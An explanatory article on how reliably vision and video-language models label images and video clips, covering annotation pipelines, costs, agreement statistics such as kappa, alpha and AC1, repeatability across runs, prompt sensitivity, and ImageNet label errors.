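# Vision and video-language models as automatic annotators: how reliable their labels are and where they err

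## How a multimodal model labels an image or a clip

Automatic annotation means using a model to label data that people would otherwise label by hand. For images and video, researchers and companies now often use multimodal models, general-purpose systems that take images or video together with text and answer in text. A model that answers a tourist's question about a photograph of a church can also, with different instructions, label each of ten thousand news clips by whether the story concerns a conflict. It does this from instructions alone, without training on that task or labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot or off-the-shelf use.

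Annotation produces a labelled dataset, a collection of items that each have an answer to one or more fixed questions. In the simplest case, the items are photographs and each answer names the object shown. Mayer, Wedel and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed example in *News on TikTok*, a dataset of 8,623 videos from 18 German-speaking news outlets. Human coders had recorded 25 variables for the videos, including the use of visual and sound elements and the news values of the story. Social scientists can count such labels to learn how much of the news is negative, and engineers can use them to train or test models.

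### Annotators, codebooks and reference labels

The choice of human labellers depends on how hard the question is and on the budget. According to *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (Mohammed, Adams and colleagues, 2026), students labelled the clips in the Human Motion Database, an early collection of human movements, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the clips in the larger Kinetics dataset. The study's own panel had two domain experts and two lay annotators who were given only the written instructions.

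*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos. When the question is fairly clear, as with clickbait, one annotator labels each video and quality staff recheck a random sample. When the question is more subjective, such as whether a video is sexually suggestive, two annotators label it independently. If they disagree, a third annotator labels it too, and the majority label is used.

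A project writes a codebook so that all of these people answer the same question in the same way. The codebook contains the definitions and rules that annotators use to choose a label, and the rules settle cases that a category's name leaves open. Under the codebook for the TikTok news videos, for example, coders judge "negative news" by topic and ignore tone, so a cheerful report about job losses still counts as negative.

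A label that a person assigns under the codebook can then serve as a reference label, the standard for scoring a model's label. Many papers call it ground truth, which overstates its accuracy because people make mistakes and codebooks have gaps. In the TikTok news data, two coders both labelled a test set of 51 videos, but outside such tests a single coder labelled each video. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), who use 603 of those videos in *What Does the Model See?*, therefore treat the human codes as references and not as error-free truth.

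### Comparing vectors or writing an answer

Two kinds of model can produce a label without training on the task. One is the dual-encoder model, which scores how well an image matches each of several texts but doesn't write text itself. The classic example is CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusted both encoders to make the vectors more similar for the N true pairs and less similar for the N² − N mismatched ones.

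To label a photograph, one writes each class name into a short template, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes the result through the text encoder. The photograph goes through the image encoder. The label is the class whose text vector lies closest in direction to the image vector:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(e_{\text{image}}(x),\ e_{\text{text}}(t(c))\big)$$

Here x is the image, c runs over the classes, t(c) is the template with the class name filled in, and the two e's are the encoders. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. If "cat", "dog" and "fox" score 0.21, 0.29 and 0.26 for an image, the label is "dog".

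The wording of the text prompt slightly affects accuracy even in SigLIP 2, a recent dual-encoder model. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. SigLIP 2 reached 83.4% accuracy with bare class names and 85.0% with the averaged vectors of seven templates. The original CLIP reached 77.0% with averaged templates.

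The formula always returns some class, even for a picture that fits none of them, so a yes-or-no question needs a similarity threshold that someone has to choose. CLIP's text encoder also took at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a full codebook entry may not fit, since a single entry with its exceptions and examples can run past a hundred words.

A multimodal model removes that second limit because it joins a vision encoder to a full language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a typical design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small network, the merger, then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. These "visual tokens" go into the prompt alongside the tokens of the instructions. The language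 model then writes its answer one token at a time, basing each token on the image, the instructions and the answer so far.

Google's Gemma 4 models cut an image into patches 16 pixels wide, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). An image 448 pixels square makes 28 × 28 = 784 patches, which a two-by-two merger like Qwen's would reduce to 196 tokens. Gemma 4 itself caps the number of tokens per image at one of five settings between 70 and 1,120. A low setting reduces the computation needed for labelling but leaves fewer tokens to represent small print or a distant face.

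Because its instructions are ordinary text, a multimodal model can take a whole codebook, answer several questions in one call and give reasons. Its output is also ordinary text, so a program has to convert it into a label, and researchers have to choose what form the model's reply must take.

### From a video to a set of frames

Most models of either kind receive a video as a selection of still frames. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a representative procedure for a model that turns several kinds of media into comparable vectors. The procedure typically starts with one frame per second. If that exceeds the frame limit, it keeps either the first frames up to the limit or an evenly spaced selection from the whole clip. Sound can be inserted between the frames in one-second segments, with a written timestamp before each piece.

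The number of frames differs a good deal between models, so two models that label the same video can receive rather different inputs. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an evaluation on video editing, Qwen3-VL received two frames per second, up to 2,048 frames, and InternVL3.5 received 32 frames whatever the length of the video. GPT-5 received frames extracted beforehand, packed four to an image for videos longer than 80 seconds. Gemini received the whole file, which Google's software then sampled.

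In one of their main set-ups, Pipal and colleagues divide the first 120 seconds of a video into sixteen equal segments and extract the frame at the midpoint of each, so the frames are 7.5 seconds apart. An event that lasts three seconds and could start at any moment has about a 40% chance (3 / 7.5) of appearing in a frame. TikTok's labelling system also uses sixteen frames per video, and Chen and colleagues list fast, continuous movements among its typical failures, because the key moment falls between two frames. Models that accept audio are less likely to miss brief sounds, since they can process it in much shorter intervals. The smaller Gemma 4 models, for example, use chunks of 40 milliseconds.

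### One clip through the pipeline

An invented clip can illustrate the labelling process, with a set-up that follows Pipal and colleagues' but has only two questions. A Swiss news outlet posts a two-minute video about a town council that has voted to close the outdoor swimming pool. The mayor defends the savings and the head of the swimming club attacks them. At 1:45 an animated "subscribe" button slides across the screen. It is gone at 1:48, and nobody mentions it aloud.

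The codebook has an entry for each question. The code for "conflict" is 1 if the story focuses on a conflict, for instance by presenting two opposing positions on a decision, and 0 if it only reports that someone made the decision. The code for "call to interact" is 1 if the video prompts viewers to like, share, comment or subscribe, even if the prompt is purely visual.

A script then assembles the prompt. The prompt begins with an instruction to act as a trained content analyst, followed by a one-sentence description of the material and the full codebook entries. Next come the outlet, its country, the caption and the hashtags. The prompt ends with an instruction to return a single JSON object (a format of named fields that programs can read) containing only whole-number codes. The model receives the sixteen frames and the soundtrack along with this text. The frames from 1:41.25 and 1:48.75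 do not show the button.

The model's raw answer is a short string, such as `{"conflict": 1, "call_to_interact": 0}`. The script parses it by finding the two fields, checking that the codebook allows each value, and writing both values into a table. An unconstrained model might instead reply with a paragraph that has a "yes" somewhere in the middle. Pipal and colleagues prevent this with a grammar that restricts the model's output to the allowed codes, and they count any answer that is still missing or invalid as wrong.

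Finally, the script compares the parsed labels with the reference labels. The human coder, who watched the whole video, entered 1 for both questions, so the conflict label matches and the other does not. The model never received the evidence for the second label, so it may have understood the codebook, but the table shows the same error as it would for a misreading. Repeating the comparison over a few hundred clips gives an agreement score.

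Industrial codebooks put more strain on the prompt. Chen and colleagues report guidelines of tens of thousands of words, in which their models tend to overlook details. They split the rules for borderline sexual content into 17 smaller items, put each one to the model as a separate yes-or-no question, and mark the video as a violation if any answer is yes. (TikTok further trains its model on its own kind of video before using it this way, so its accuracy figures do not describe an off-the-shelf model.)

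### The models, past and present

In 2021 CLIP made it practical to label images with classes that nobody had trained a classifier for. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that could take an image and a page of instructions together. Models that accept video followed, and then models such as Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) that also take the sound.

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) provides a good list of models in use in late 2026, with tests of 26 of them on rendered photographs of solar installation and vehicle repair. The commercial models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, include Gemma 4 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Researchers who need sound and want to run everything on their own hardware can choose Qwen3-Omni, Nemotron-3 Nano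 Omni or MiniCPM-o 4.5, all of which Pipal and colleagues use. Much of the published evidence on annotation still concerns GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which are several generations old.

### What the labels cost

The main reason to use a model for annotation is to save money, and saving time is almost as important. *Video Understanding* (2026) reports that annotating 10,000 videos for QVHighlights, a 2021 dataset, cost about $16,000 and took three months. For NExT-QA, from the same year, 100 undergraduates spent a year annotating about 5,000 videos. TikTok spends tens of millions of dollars a month on annotation. At the low end, Mohammed and colleagues assume three minutes per video at $8 an hour, or 40 cents to decide whether to keep or discard each one.

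Pipal and colleagues give the most detailed figures for models. With sixteen frames and sound as input, their six open-weight models took between 0.36 and 1.11 seconds per news video to answer nine codebook questions on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud prices of autumn 2026, that comes to $0.34 to $1.13 per 1,000 videos. With only a speech transcript and on-screen text as input, the time falls to between 0.09 and 0.26 seconds per video and the cost to between $0.09 and $0.27 per 1,000, excluding transcription and text recognition. At 40 cents each, a thousand videos would cost $400. The tasks differ, but the gap is several hundredfold, so it would remain large even if the comparison were quite imprecise.

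Commercial models cost more, and how much more varies widely. *ACT as Human* (2025) estimates that having people label the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-10 would cost $4,000, at 8 cents each, while one pass with GPT-4o would cost about $100. Jayasekara and Trummer (2026), in *Demonstrating TACT*, warn that a single yes-or-no query over a large image collection can cost more than $5,000 with GPT-4o. Their system therefore combines both kinds of model, so it can filter images with cheap vector comparisons or with a multimodal model. It also packs several images into one grid so that they share the cost of a call.

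The strongest models can cost more than a fast human worker on a low wage. For the 1,378 images in *RealityBench*, Perrault and colleagues paid list prices of $0.70 with Gemma 4 31B, $16.36 with Claude Opus 5.5, $30.05 with GPT-6 Astra and $41.35 with Claude Fable 5.1. Those prices include the reasoning that some models write before they answer. One human pass over the same images would cost about $11 if the person needs 3 seconds per image and earns $10 an hour, and about $165 if the person needs 12 seconds and earns about $36 an hour.

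The models have a more consistent advantage in speed. TikTok's annotators take 35 to 80 seconds per video, while its text-writing model takes 5.5 to 12 seconds. The company revises its guidelines about once a month and must retrain its annotators each time before they can produce new labels, whereas a zero-shot model needs only a new prompt.

TikTok's system still sends people the videos on which the model's confidence is low, and on subjective questions a human annotator labels every video alongside the model. Human labour fell by 85% for inappropriate promotional content, 52% for clickbait and 27% for sexually suggestive content. TikTok projects that commercial models would cost 34 to 51% as much per video as a human annotator, and that its own locally run models would cost about 7% as much.

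## What agreement scores measure and what they leave out

Cheap labels save money only if they are good enough to use. Studies usually offer a single number as evidence that they are, such as 94% agreement or a kappa of 0.7, but such numbers can measure quite different properties.

Repeatability is whether a model gives the same item the same label on a second run or under a reworded prompt. It is separate from agreement between different models that label the same items. Most published scores measure agreement with people, by comparing a model's labels with human reference labels. No agreement score directly captures validity, which is whether a label measures what the researcher wants to measure.

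A model can give consistent labels, agree with other models and still be wrong. Pipal and colleagues asked their models whether TikTok news videos contained music. Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 E4B received sixteen frames and the soundtrack from each video in a random subsample of 150. Both answered "no" every time, so they agreed perfectly, but human coders had heard music in 72% of those videos. When the researchers ran 50 videos a second time with all nine codebook questions, the two models reproduced 99.0% and 99.8% of their codes.

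The gap is usually smaller than that. The six models that Pipal and colleagues tested agreed with each other on whether a story is negative news at an alpha of 0.70 (alpha is defined below; 1 is perfect agreement). Their alphas with the human codes ranged from 0.31 to 0.60.

Labels can agree with human ones and still be invalid. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, points out that annotators can agree closely because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. The TikTok codes for negative news, for example, ignore tone, so they would be an invalid measure of how gloomy news presenters sound, however well the coders and models agreed. When a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the item and the rule may allow more than one defensible answer, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue about text annotation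 in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

### The scores and their formulas

Raw agreement, written P<sub>o</sub>, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two people who answer "no" to almost everything will agree on almost everything, even if they never look at the items. Chance-corrected coefficients try to subtract that kind of agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

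$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The formula for P<sub>e</sub>, the agreement expected by chance, applies to yes-or-no labels, where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of items that each annotator marks "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the annotators agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

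Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{M}{M-1}\,2p(1-p)$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and D<sub>e</sub> is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. The second formula again covers the yes-or-no case in which every annotator labels every item. M is the total number of labels, and p is the share that are "yes". Alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, which makes it popular in content analysis. For two annotators, alpha only approximately equals Cohen's kappa, though James treats them as identical. Alpha pools the annotators' labels while kappa keeps their shares separate, as the formulas in *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) show.

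Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different chance term. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the general version for K classes, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of all labels that fall in class k:

$$AC1 = \frac{P_o - P_e^*}{1 - P_e^*}, \qquad P_e^* = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k)$$

With two classes, P<sub>e</sub>* becomes 2p(1 − p).

These coefficients treat both annotators alike. Precision and recall treat one of them as the reference. Let TP be the number of items that both mark positive, FP the number that only the model marks, and FN the number that only the reference marks. Then

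$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class in turn, with that class as the positive one, and takes the plain average:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}$$

For the Gemma music labels, Pipal and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.22 across "yes" and "no" for both models. A model that always answers "no" would get the same score if 28% of the videos have no music. Its precision for "no" would be 0.28 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.44, while its F1 for "yes" would be 0.

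### A worked example with a rare class

Suppose a model and a human coder each check the same 1,000 clips for traffic accidents. Each marks 50 clips as showing one, including 30 that both mark. Only the model marks another 20, only the human marks another 20, and neither marks the remaining 930. They agree on 30 + 930 = 960 clips, or 96%.

If two annotators each mark 5% of clips as accidents and agree on 96% of all clips, the chance term for kappa is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.96. If each annotator instead marked 500 of 1,000 clips, 480 of them shared, raw agreement would still be 96%, but both chance terms would be 0.5 and both coefficients 0.92.

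| | Rare class | Balanced classes | Rare class, model always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by model / human / both | 50 / 50 / 30 | 500 / 500 / 480 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 60% | 96% | undefined |
| Recall | 60% | 96% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

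Raw agreement is the share of clips on which the two labels match. Kappa and alpha rescale agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance from the annotators' "yes" rates and 1 is perfect agreement. Recall is the share of human-marked accidents that the model finds, and precision is the share of clips the model flags that the human also marked as accidents. In the last column, the model is useless for finding accidents, but raw agreement and AC1 barely drop.

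Someone collecting accident clips should look at precision and recall first, and decide whether it is worse to miss relevant videos or to keep irrelevant ones. Mohammed and colleagues used models to screen videos by title and description alone. Qwen 3.6 had a higher F1 than Gemma 4 31B (0.435 against 0.401), but the researchers favoured Gemma because it kept 86% of the relevant videos, while Qwen kept 57%. Only 26% of the videos Gemma kept were relevant, but people could discard the rest later.

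Recall for a rare class is also estimated from few items. In the example, only 50 of the 1,000 test clips belong to the class, so the 95% confidence interval around the 60% recall runs from about 46% to 72%. James recommends reporting such intervals with every agreement score.

### The dispute over kappa

Two annotators can agree on 96% of items and still have a kappa of 0.58, a result that many researchers find odd and call the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media text, two people checked model outputs that were mostly correct. In some subsets where one of them had approved every item, kappa fell to 0.000, while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high. This follows from the formula. If one annotator always answers "yes", then p<sub>1</sub> = 1, and P<sub>e</sub> and P<sub>o</sub> both equal the other annotator's share of "yes" answers, so kappa's numerator,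 P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>, is zero.

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa computes chance agreement, P<sub>e</sub>, from all the labels, as if annotators had assigned every one at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts this objection with a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability when the subjects are nearly all alike. On that view, the low kappa is accurate. If 95% of clips have no accident, most of the agreement comes from easy clips and provides little evidence that the annotators can recognise an accident.

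*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1 avoids low values because its chance term can't exceed 0.5. But Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label independently. In the example above, two people who each marked a random 5% of the clips without watching any would agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa would be about 0 and their AC1 about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner also report Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 estimates a different quantity from kappa, so switching to it does not repair kappa.

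A high AC1 for a rare class is weak evidence by itself, and a low kappa may mean only that the class is rare. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before they see the results, and to report it with raw agreement, the share of positives for each label and at least one alternative coefficient. This advice seems right to me, and following it takes little work.

Raw agreement also rises when a codebook has many labels that rarely apply. Menzner and Leidner describe three people who tagged sentences from news articles with any of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose two types that neither of the others chose. The three still matched on 89% of their yes-or-no decisions, because they all left most of the 31 types unselected. The same would happen if annotators labeled photographs using a long list of possible objects.

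### Where the thresholds come from

Content analysts often follow Klaus Krippendorff, who recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 and allowed tentative conclusions from 0.667. Landis and Koch proposed another popular scale in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the bands are inappropriate for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

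No calculation shows that labels become usable at an agreement score of 0.667 or 0.8, and the mix of items in the test set can move a model's score above or below either threshold. Conflict stories make up 33% of the test videos that Pipal and colleagues selected but 14% of the full collection, because they oversampled rare classes. Suppose a model finds 80% of conflict stories and correctly labels 90% of the other videos as not conflict. With these same error rates in both sets, its kappa would be about 0.70 on the test videos and 0.60 on the full collection, and its precision would fall from 80% to 57%.

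The choice of score matters just as much. Some macro-F1 values in Pipal and colleagues' study reached 0.94, but only 12% of the 252 alphas they computed reached 0.667. Those alphas covered seven mostly verbal questions, six models and six forms of input. Two trained coders had reached between 0.82 and 1.00 on the same questions in the 51-video test.

### Repeating the same request

Pipal and colleagues' re-run is a fairly clean test of repeatability. They ran 50 news videos, each in six forms of input, through six open-weight models twice, with identical settings on the same GPU. They switched off written reasoning and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token. The models reproduced between 97.3% and 99.8% of individual codes, but small rates of change add up over nine questions. Qwen3-Omni, the least stable model, repeated all nine codes for 81%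 of video-input combinations, and Gemma 4 E4B did so for 98%.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers because a server processes many requests together in a batch. The make-up of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference sometimes changes which one the model picks. Customers of a commercial model can't fix this themselves.

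Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*. They used Gemini models to judge from 43 home videos whether a child showed signs of autism. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0, they ran eight set-ups, some of which added example videos or a separate scoring step. They repeated each with different random seeds, and between 16.3% and 37.2% of the clips changed label at least once. In a stricter test, they sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the identical request five times, and accuracy still varied by 7 points between the best and worst runs.

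Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Pipal and colleagues' models wrote only a few codes, while Gemini reasoned at length before its verdict, so an early difference between runs could affect more of the text that followed. Li and colleagues also counted a clip as changed if any run differed, and many of their clips were probably borderline. With 43 clips, each one accounts for 2.3 percentage points. It is safest for researchers to measure repeatability on their own task.

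An aggregate score can stay nearly the same across runs even when individual labels change. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system that finds the frame showing a bug in a gameplay video. In three runs on 350 videos, the system found the right frame for many videos in one run but missed it in another. These changes roughly cancelled out, so F1 stayed close to 0.79. This inconsistency matters to anyone who acts on individual labels, though it may not matter to someone who only needs a total.

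A model can also give the same wrong label in every run. Li and colleagues' simplest set-up, a single call without examples, labelled nine of the 31 typically developing children as autistic in all three runs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models gave their most frequent answer to a question about an image 93% of the time over five runs, but their mean accuracy was 18%. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of clips that a system labels correctly in every run, which was 60.5% for the single call, compared with an average accuracy of 69.0%.

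### Changing the prompt

Changing the order in which a prompt lists the possible answers can alter a model's labels far more than re-running the same prompt. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) tested how label order affects Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a small model from 2024. The model labelled about 14,700 pairs of an image and a sentence by whether the image supported the sentence ("entailment"), contradicted it or left the matter open. At temperature 0, only 48% of the pairs received the same label under all six orders of the three labels.

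Accuracy changed little between two of the orders, from 44.5% to 41.3%, but the share of pairs labelled "entailment" rose from 57.1% to 82.7%. The reference share was 35%. A researcher who used these labels to estimate how often images support their captions would have got very different answers from the two prompts, both far too high.

Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on video when they changed the prompt's content. Adding four example videos lowered recall from 86.1% to 55.6%, and then adding notes on what is normal at each age raised it to 91.7%. Accuracy stayed between 65.9% and 69.0%. Comparing prompts by accuracy alone could hide such shifts, so it helps to compare the share of positive labels too.

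Rewording has milder effects, at least in the available tests on images. *PARC* (2025) found that all the models it tested were sensitive to the prompt, but less so to simple rephrasing, such as turning a question into an instruction, than to changes that altered the correct answer. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a benchmark that scores consistency under rephrasing separately from correctness, so a repeated mistake does not count as a success.

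The position of the media in the prompt can also affect results. When Pipal and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B only the sound of the news videos, its macro-F1 on the verbal questions was 0.69 with the audio before the instructions and 0.76 with the audio after them. Once the model also had frames, the difference shrank to 0.01. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested the order of the images, with questions about how a camera had moved between two pictures. Swapping the pictures should reverse the answer, but over 300 swaps GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a hard spatial task, so the figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary labelling, but image order could also affect any codebook question that compares two images.

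Putting several items into one call saves money, and Pipal and colleagues cite a study of their own on text items in which it reduced accuracy only slightly. The result may not hold for images packed into a grid, because they share a limited number of visual tokens.

A company can change the model behind a commercial service without changing the model's name, and a re-run on the same afternoon would not reveal the change. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by archiving the exact weights. With a commercial model, they can re-run a fixed set of labelled clips every few weeks and compare the new labels with the old ones item by item.

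## Sorting images into a fixed list of classes

The simplest way to label images is to sort them into a fixed list of classes, such as the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet-1k. Published results on this task range from excellent to poor, even for a single model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one sample of photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it had four classes to choose from and 74.7% when it had a thousand. The study tested five multimodal models with three answer formats and relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs to check the answers.

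### Three answer formats

With open answers, the model names the main object in its own words, for example "golden retriever puppy", and a program finds the class whose text vector is closest to that of the answer. CLIP makes the same kind of comparison, but uses the vector of the image instead of the answer. Older studies searched the answer for the exact name of a class, which fails whenever the model uses a synonym. Comparing vectors avoids that problem, but the results depend on the encoder and on whether the researchers put the class names into templates. Across these choices, GPT-4o's open answers scored between 63.9% and 70.9% against ImageNet's original labels.

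With the full list, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and the model has to return one. With multiple choice, the prompt contains a few options, usually four. One is the reference label and the others are wrong answers, called distractors.

Models given the full list of classes sometimes answer with something that is not on it. InternVL3.5 did so for 0.9% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision, an older open-weight model, for 26.8%. About a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers were fragments of a listed name, and 6% were variants of "I don't know". Earlier studies marked all off-list answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead map each one to the nearest class, as they do with open answers. On photographs that show at least one listed class, this mapping made 23% of GPT-4o's off-list answers correct and 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's. Overall accuracy on the original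 labels rose by 1 point for GPT-4o and by 9 points for LLaVA-OneVision.

Mapping also makes off-list answers look like any other label, so a person can no longer spot them and check them. Most of GPT-4o's mapped answers were still wrong. Off-list answers are more common when no class fits, and GPT-4o gave one for 16.4% of the photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. It therefore makes sense to store the raw answer beside the mapped one.

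The best format varied by model. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better with the full list and mapping than with open answers (76.4% versus 70.9% for GPT-4o). Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better with open answers, LLaVA-OneVision by 9 points.

Smaller choices can matter just as much for weaker models. When the prompt numbered the classes and the models had to answer with a number instead of a name, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on a sample of 625 images fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, while GPT-4o's fell from 74.2% to 70.2%. Sending ten images per request instead of one cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy to 27.2% and left GPT-4o's unchanged. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, a 2025 comparison that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also found that better models are less sensitive to the prompt.

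However, even GPT-4o's accuracy depended on which images were sent in the same request. It was 75.8% when each batch of ten mixed the classes at random and 86.0% when all ten images had the same original label, because the model tended to repeat one answer for the whole batch. The same effect could go unnoticed when someone labels a folder of photographs in order, with similar pictures side by side, but shuffling the images first avoids it.

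### Why GPT-4o scores 75% or 99.6%

The multiple-choice test used 625 photographs, one per class, and scored the answers against the original labels. Only the distractors changed.

| Options offered to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original label and 3 random classes | 99.6% |
| Original label and 3 classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Original label and 3 classes that a strong classifier confuses with it | 90.7% |
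| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

Random distractors make the task very easy. If five of the other 999 classes look enough like a mink to confuse the model, three random distractors will include at least one of them only about 1.5% of the time. The model usually has to tell a mink from things like a toaster, a pier and a bagpipe, whereas the full list always contains all five similar classes.

Classes with similar names often don't look alike. The names closest to "lens cap" are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", but none of these objects looks much like a lens cap. To get harder distractors, Kisel and colleagues chose the classes that EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, most often confuses with the correct one.

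The full list also includes classes for other objects in the picture. If a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a model that answers "computer keyboard" is marked wrong under the original label. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers made sure that none of the wrong options offered alongside the original label was a valid label for the image.

Multiple-choice testing can hide errors in the reference labels. The sample included 36 photographs that each show one class but were originally labelled as another. With random distractors, GPT-4o chose the wrong original label for nearly all of them because no other option fitted better, and the scoring counted those answers as correct. When the options included both the original and corrected labels, it chose the corrected one about half the time.

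The full-list result is the relevant one for annotation, because nobody can make sure the right answer is among four options for an unlabelled photograph without already knowing it. A high multiple-choice score is informative only if the codebook has just a few classes.

### ImageNet's wrong labels

ImageNet's labels date from 2012, and researchers have long known that many are wrong or incomplete. In their study of dual-encoder models, Volkov and colleagues put the share of labels with some kind of problem at around 20%. The dataset's creators collected photographs with search queries, then asked crowd workers to verify a given label for each one. A worker who confirmed a mouse had no reason to mention a keyboard in the same photograph, so each photograph ended up with one label, often for something other than its most prominent object.

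Some of the classes are faulty too. The word "sunglass" originally meant a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show the same thing as those in "sunglasses". The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all the photographs in 625 of the 1,000 classes. The 625 exclude most wild animals, which non-experts can't label reliably, but include about 120 dog breeds. The annotators could give an image several labels or none. They found more than one class in 38% of the photographs and no valid class in 4%. In a further 9.5%, the original label was not among the new ones.

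A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the new labels for the image. The table gives each multimodal model's result in the format where it did better.

| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | multimodal | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | multimodal | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% |
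| GPT-4o | multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | dual-encoder | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02 gained nothing because it had learned from ImageNet's training labels and picked up the dataset's labeling patterns, such as which object in a crowded scene gets the label. On single-class photographs whose original label was wrong, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

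Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct when a photograph has no valid class, which slightly raises every model's score. Without those photographs, GPT-4o would score about 81.6%.

The same research group has since relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs have more than one label, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier corrections.

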